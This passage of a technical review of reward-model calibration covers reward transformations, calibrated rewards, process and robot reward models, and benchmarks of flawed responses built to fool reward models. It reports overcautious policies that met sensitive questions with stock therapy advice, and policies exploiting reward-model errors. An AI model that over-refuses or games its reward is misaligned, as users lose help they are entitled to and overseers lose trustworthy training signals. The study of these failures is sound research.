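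This form is useful for combining objectives, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 10% chance of being harmless, and another has a 50% chance of each. Each response's raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to zero. The transformed rewards add up to −2.41 for the first response and −1.39 for the second, so the balanced response ranks higher. Balashankar's team object that this heavily penalises weakness on any one objective. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses by each reward but not by the sum of rewards, so training on several rewards does not isolate the effect of size.

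Other recent methods work on the responses in one training group. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) replaces each reward with the value that a response of its rank would have under a normal distribution:

advantage = Φ⁻¹((rank − 1/2) / N)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and N is the group size. In a group of eight, the top response always gets 1.53, whereas GRPO could give it up to 2.65. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that ranks alone lose too much information, and proposes a version that keeps some information about the gaps between rewards but compresses extreme ones.

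The table shows four of these transformations applied to a group of four responses whose true values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each figure is the transformed score minus the group's average, except in the last row. The reference response is as good as the second-worst in the group and gets the same score. For the quantiles, the four responses stand in for the reference policy.

| Transformation | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4 | Scores 3, 6, 9, 12 | Scores 1, 2, 3, 100 |
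|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.33, −0.10, 0.14, 0.29 | −0.58, −0.12, 0.33, 0.37 | −0.36, −0.13, 0.11, 0.38 |
| Log of logistic | −0.70, −0.08, 0.30, 0.48 | −2.10, 0.26, 0.90, 0.95 | −0.73, −0.11, 0.27, 0.58 |
| Quantile | −0.38, −0.13, 0.13, 0.38 | −0.38, −0.13, 0.13, 0.38 | −0.38, −0.13, 0.13, 0.38 |
| Normal quantile | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 |

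When the top score is inflated to 100, all four transformations still give the second-best response a positive advantage, unlike raw scores or GRPO. But the two logistic versions are sensitive to scale errors, because the accuracy of their probabilities depends on the level calibration of the score gaps. When the scores are three times too large, the logistic reward barely separates the two best responses, and the log version reinforces a response that is worse than average.

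The logistic reward approaches quantile calibration as scores are stretched. σ(score − reference score) approaches 1 for any response that beats the reference and 0 for any that loses, so its average over many reference responses approaches the response's quantile. An overconfident reward model, whose score differences are too large, therefore turns the logistic method into quantile calibration even if no one chose that method.

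### A reward that stayed calibrated during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, instead tried to make the reward sizes accurate. Their reward model is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then corrected the probabilities with a slope and an offset on the log-odds, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. They kept this correction fixed throughout training.

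The policy, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on mathematics problems with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward directly affected the updates. Each run had 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 answers. An automatic checker recorded whether each answer was right, but the reward model did not see the result. These records made it possible to measure calibration on the policy's answers as they changed during training, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

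For comparison, they trained another policy with a judge built on the same language model. This judge used the same prompt and correction procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

| Measure | Decision model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
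| AUC (ranking of correct above wrong answers) | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Policy's accuracy on 500 test problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The second row shows the reward–truth gap, which overoptimisation would have increased. For the decision model, the gap stayed nearly constant and below zero, so on average the reward never overstated how often the policy was right.

Halving the calibration error did not produce a clearly better policy. The 1.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1 and comes from one run per reward. Testing the same saved policy twice gave results almost a point apart. Both policies beat the original's 72.2%, and the one trained with the decision model matched a policy trained on the answer key, at 76.9%. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

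Agnihotri and Kapoor explain the small difference by the composition of the groups. In 57% of them, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was nothing useful to learn from comparing them, and a better reward could help only in the rest. The way the updates work probably also contributed, because much of the ordinary judge's error came from undervaluing correct answers. When all eight answers are correct, subtracting the group average removes any undervaluation they share. In a mixed group, undervaluing the correct answers shrinks their lead over the wrong ones, which slows learning but does not change its direction.

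The decision model also ranked answers better than the ordinary judge. In groups with one correct answer, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the judge, so even a clear gain in the policy could have come from better ranking. A test of reward size alone would train one policy on the decision model's probabilities before the slope and offset correction and another on the probabilities after it, since the correction preserves their order. The experiment did not include this comparison.

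### Weighting updates by how easily their sign could flip

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how much each response counts. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features of the response, h, by a list of weights and adds up the results. The team calculate how much those weights would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance between h and the group's average features

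A small Δ means that a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, and their features are 2 and 10 away from the average. Their Δ values are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response's advantage falls to 0.3 and the second's falls to −0.5.

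The method therefore shrinks some updates and reverses others. The team set ε so that a chosen share of each batch falls below it, and that share was 40% in a test with several group sizes. A reversal can change the order of two responses, so the method does more than change reward size.

The table shows the percentage of the time that a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. Dr.GRPO is the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

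| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | With sign weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

The method helped most where ordinary training went badly, and the benefit shrank as the reward model got more training data. Even if stopped at its best point, the ordinary run on Pythia 1B would not have matched the method. A KL penalty was still necessary, since both methods collapsed with a coefficient of 0.001. The team used the gold reward model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.

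Sign weighting offers little protection against an inflated score. In the group scored 1, 2, 3 and 100, the second-best response has an advantage of −23.5. The negative sign is wrong, but the advantage is so far from zero that the sign can easily look reliable. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets only errors of sign.

### Correcting sizes or ignoring them

Level calibration keeps information that quantiles discard, but it requires labels and can fail when the responses change. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the reward model gave an average probability of a correct answer of 0.28, while the true share was 0.17. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for progress. It averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, whereas an answer key would have separated them by a full point. The policy reached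 74.1%, which was within noise of the 75.3% reached by training on the answer key. On programming problems, the correction fitted to mathematics left a calibration error of 0.142, and using 100 labelled programs reduced it to 0.090.

A correction can also increase error. Raj tested the method on a dataset where five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, took the place of five raters. With reward models trained only on coherence, the method reduced the error on coherence by 42% for one language model and increased it by 171% for another.

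Adjusting the slope and offset also cannot correct a single response's inflated score, because it stretches or shifts all the scores together. A more flexible correction could lower that score, but only if the labelled data contained similar responses, and the reference policy may almost never write the most damaging ones.

Perfectly calibrated scores are not always the best for choosing between responses either. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, sample several responses and choose one with a probability that grows exponentially with its score times a weight. They fit the weight to a small set of responses with known true rewards, to make the chosen responses as good as possible. Their analysis of questions with two possible answers implies that the best weight can differ greatly from the calibrated one. Suppose the score gap in favour of the correct answer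 is a perfectly calibrated log-odds, normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Choosing each answer with its predicted probability gives the correct answer about 68% of the time. Tripling every score raises this to about 74%, and always taking the higher score gives 76%. The tripled scores are badly overconfident, but they lead to better choices because the ranking is usually right.

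Quantile calibration needs no labels, but it requires many scored reference responses for each prompt, and it stops distinguishing responses once the policy is much better than its starting point. At β = 0.01, about 63% of the optimal policy's responses would be among the reference policy's top 1%. A sample of 100 reference responses can hardly separate these, so most would get the same or nearly the same reward. Quantiles also give every prompt the same average reward, so the average no longer indicates which prompts are hard. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* points out that raw scores can't indicate this either unless they share fixed reference points across prompts. Rewards that are calibrated probabilities of a correct answer have such points.

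The most serious loss occurs on prompts where the responses are about equally good. If a calibrated reward model scores eight correct answers between 0.93 and 0.97, the largest advantage without division by the standard deviation is about 0.02, and the policy barely changes. The normal-quantile method gives the top answer an advantage of 1.53, the same as in a group where one answer is right and seven are wrong. This would have affected most groups in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment.

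The harm depends on what causes the small differences. If they are random, the updates largely cancel, and the run with random rewards ended close to where it started. If they reflect a consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, the updates on every prompt will push the policy toward that preference.

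## Calibration measured in existing reward models

Few developers correct the size of their reward model's scores before training on them. Several groups have measured how far off these scores are, which determines whether developers need to correct them. If reward models that rank well also tend to be well calibrated, a high score on an accuracy benchmark is also some evidence of good calibration.

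### Calibration on pairs of responses

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early measurement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, sorted test pairs by the gap between the two scores, and compared the accuracy at each gap with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the predictions very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

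Bai and colleagues found that accuracy falls when both responses score above a threshold, and falls further as the threshold rises. They warn that calibration gets worse at high scores, but the drop in accuracy does not by itself show miscalibration, because two very good responses usually have similar scores, and a calibrated reward model should be right only slightly more than half the time when the gap between scores is small.

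Their training experiments are stronger evidence. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained policies with PPO against the first reward model and scored the policies with the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second was lower, so the first had probably become too high for the responses the policy was now writing. Larger reward models were more robust. This method cannot detect errors that both reward models share, and they may well share some because they learned from the same kind of data.

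One policy's harmlessness scores fell in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues conclude that they had over-optimised for harmlessness. Many of their earlier policies had answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as seeking therapy.

Later reward models have also been fairly well calibrated on fixed sets of pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error was below 0.1 with every method tested. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when they predicted a clear winner. These results may be better than usual because the paper considered only training settings that gave a calibration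 error below 0.05 on held-out comparisons.

*RewardUQ* also describes how the arbitrary constant in reward scores can distort estimates of uncertainty. Some developers train several reward models and measure uncertainty by how much their scores for a response differ. If each model has a different constant, these scores differ even when the gaps between responses are identical across models. The usual remedy is a training penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero.

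The same training sometimes improves both ranking and calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both measures for three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, with responses grouped into bad, normal and good. The original language model had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. Training it as a reward model changed these to 81.0% and 10.6%, and a further training method brought them to 90.9% and 5.2%. Three versions of one model are too few to show whether the two measures usually improve together.

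### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, studied this question with the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt they used has four responses, one of them correct. To turn four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

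P(response i is the best) = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all four responses

Their appendix gives this formula without the exponential. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so the formula yields probabilities only if its terms are already exponentiated scores.

If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Tripling the scores changes the probabilities to 91%, 5%, 5% and 0.2% but leaves the ranking unchanged. Thies and colleagues pooled the four probabilities from every prompt and calculated their expected calibration error. If the first set of probabilities is exactly right, the tripled scores have a calibration error of about 0.19. This is half the amount by which they overstate the top response's probability, because the measure averages the errors over all four responses.

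Reward models with low calibration error also tended to be accurate. Calibration error correlated more strongly with the overall leaderboard score than with the score in any single category. The correlation was imperfect, so some reward models did better on one measure than on the other. Thies and colleagues conclude that calibration reflects an aspect of quality that accuracy does not.

Part of the correlation may come from how calibration was measured. If a reward model's score gaps are so large that it gives its top choice a probability of nearly 100% on every prompt, its calibration error is (1 − accuracy)/2, or 0.20 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.05 at 90%. Among reward models this overconfident, calibration error depends only on accuracy. At the other extreme, a reward model that gives all four responses the same score has a calibration error of zero, just as it can on pairs. Comparing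 reward models of equal accuracy would show more clearly how much the size of their scores differs.

Calibration error was most closely related to accuracy in the Safety category and in Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question. The relation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance are matters of degree, so confidence can vary with quality, while a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong. Category size may also explain the pattern. Focus and Safety each have more than twice as many prompts as either of the other two categories, so they have more influence on a calibration error pooled over all prompts.

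A reward model can also be calibrated on pairs but not on the choice of the best response. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are evenly divided among the other four orders. Each response beats each of the others half the time, so a model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. Equal scores also imply that a third of people like each response best, but only a sixth like B best, because most people rank it second. The example reverses one that Thies and colleagues use to show that correct pairwise probabilities don't guarantee correct probabilities for whole rankings.

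Thies and colleagues used a fixed set of responses and did not train policies, so their study cannot show whether the better-calibrated reward models would train better policies. They leave that question to future work.

### How the choice of training pairs sets the size of scores

Developers often build comparisons by drawing N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such data. In their simplest case, the rejected response is a separate random draw. If no single response is very likely, the ideal score is then approximately

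score = (N − 1) × log F + constant

where F is the share of possible responses that are no better than this one. The ranking is correct for every N, but the score gaps grow in proportion to N − 1. The table compares a response at the 90th percentile with one at the median.

| Responses drawn, N | Score gap | Predicted probability that the better one wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
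| 16 | 8.8 | over 99.9% |

Each response is as good in the last row as in the first. All three reward models are calibrated on the kind of pairs they learned from, but at least two must be miscalibrated on any other set of pairs that all three score. Training against the third model at a given KL coefficient β is like training against the first with β divided by 15. If the N responses come from the reference policy and β is 1, the KL-penalised optimum is exactly the best-of-N policy.

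In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N draws, so the better response wins every comparison in the data. Widening the gap between their scores then always lowers the loss, so the size of the scores depends on the network's limits and how long training lasts. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the simple case as N grows.

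Differences between people can also distort scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied preferences that depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as who is asking. They proved that if the compared pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of winning, which can differ from ranking them by average usefulness. Their proof covers only the order of the scores. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) extends it to their values.

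### Process reward models

A process reward model scores a partly finished solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this interpretation directly by having language models complete each partial solution many times and counting how often the answer was correct.

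The study focused mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, using solutions written by six language models. The table shows the model's expected calibration error before and after a correction, both on MATH500, 500 problems similar to its training data, and on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
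|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Before the correction, most of the error was overestimation. Predictions above the true success rate accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and for about 97% to 99% on AIME. Park and colleagues explain that success depends partly on which language model continues the solution, and the process reward model doesn't have this information. A strong model may correctly finish a partial solution that a weaker one would get wrong.

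To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the process reward model's last layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They trained it on solutions to 500 other problems. For the 10th percentile, the training loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, which makes the prediction cautious. The new layer can use the content of the solution, so it can also change how solutions rank. Standard corrections, such as dividing all the log-odds by one number, reduced the error less, especially on AIME.

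The lowest error in the table, 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is weak evidence of good calibration, because the model solves only 0.4% of the problems and predicting zero every time would do about as well. When Park and colleagues gave every range of predictions equal weight, the corrected error was 0.131 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.399 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two later papers use parts of this approach. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also measures overestimation separately from total error. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the correction requires choosing the quantiles in advance and that it learns each one separately, so a predicted 10th percentile could exceed the predicted median.

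Best-of-n doesn't need calibrated scores to choose a solution, but Park and colleagues show that calibration matters for deciding how many solutions to draw. If each solution is correct with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one correct solution is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

Reaching a 99% chance (C) of at least one correct solution takes 7 solutions when each has a 50% chance (p) of being correct, and 90 when p is 5%. If a process reward model predicts 50% but the true chance is 5%, drawing 7 solutions gives only a 30% chance of a correct one.

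They tested this rule on MATH500 with a maximum of 64 solutions per problem, always using the original scores to choose among the solutions. With Llama-3.2-1B, drawing all 64 every time gave an accuracy of 47.6%. When the number of draws was also based on the original scores, it averaged about one per problem and accuracy fell to 22.8%, the same as without a reward model. When it was based on the corrected scores, it averaged about 41 and accuracy was 46.2%. The difference comes from the number of draws, but not all of the benefit is due to better calibration, because the corrected version used the cautious 10th percentile. On AIME, the rule with corrected scores drew over 90% of the maximum and saved little computation.

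### Robot reward models

Robotics researchers measure both the order of reward scores and their size. Their reward models are often vision-language models that estimate a robot's progress on a task from video. The OpenGVL leaderboard uses a rank measure called Value-Order Correlation to check whether estimated progress rises in the order of the video's frames. The leaderboard includes only successful attempts, so a model would get a perfect result if it scored every frame higher than the one before, whatever the robot was doing.

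Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, instead measure absolute error. Their benchmark has 2,831 videos of successful and failed attempts, each with a human-checked rating from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Of the 22 models they tested, their own RoboReward 8B had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.665 levels, and the worst model's was 1.607. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common. Errors also varied widely between robots and settings, with GPT-5's ranging from 0.283 on one set of videos to 1.366 on another.

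Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks, using reward models saved at different stages of their training. Reward models with lower absolute error tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then used two reward models to train policies for a real robot arm and tested each policy 20 times per task.

| Source of reward | Mean absolute error | Success at moving a toy | Success at opening a drawer |
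|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

These are some of the few experiments that link absolute error in reward scores to the performance of trained policies, but absolute error also reflects ranking. If four attempts deserve ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, it ranks them perfectly but has an error of 1, which is worse than Gemini's. Longer training probably improves both a reward model's ranking and the level of its scores, and the team did not report a rank measure that would help separate the two. In another of their simulations, rewards with five levels of progress trained policies about as well as continuous rewards, which suggests that fine distinctions in level matter little. Learned rewards for success or failure alone did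 much worse.

### Responses written to fool reward models

Most of these tests use ordinary responses, but training can lead a policy to unusual ones that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs. Each pair contains a good response and one with a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing reasoning step or polished writing that hides an error. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good responses and GPT-5-mini rewrote them with a flaw at nearly the same length. The other 419 pairs come from a difficult part of RewardBench.

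Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, and each fell below 70% on at least one type of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 90.9 on RewardBench in experiments by Razin and colleagues, got 74.2% overall. Calculations from the published results show that it was right on about 85% of the general pairs but only 66% of the professional ones. On pairs where the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats, it scored the good response higher only 21% of the time. Another reward model, RM-Mistral, did better on the professional pairs than on the general ones, so unfamiliar subject matter isn't the only cause of errors.

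These are ranking errors, so no order-preserving change to the scores could correct them. Liu and colleagues instead changed the weights in the reward model's last layer. They found the features that distinguished flawed responses from good ones in pairs the model had ranked wrongly, and removed those features' influence from the weights. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

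When a policy exploits a reward model, the cause may therefore be a ranking error on an unfamiliar kind of response rather than an inflated score. The benchmark doesn't measure how often training would lead a policy to such responses, because no policy was trained against these reward models. It also counts small and large mistakes equally, although the size of a mistake can matter a lot in training with a KL penalty.

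Bai and colleagues found large mistakes of this kind in 2022. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their largest reward model was confidently wrong about three comparisons. In each, one response admitted not knowing the answer and the other was detailed and well written but misleading. In the worst case, a question about US presidential elections, the response the model preferred gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic researchers had written that response, while the reward model had learned only from responses written by language models.
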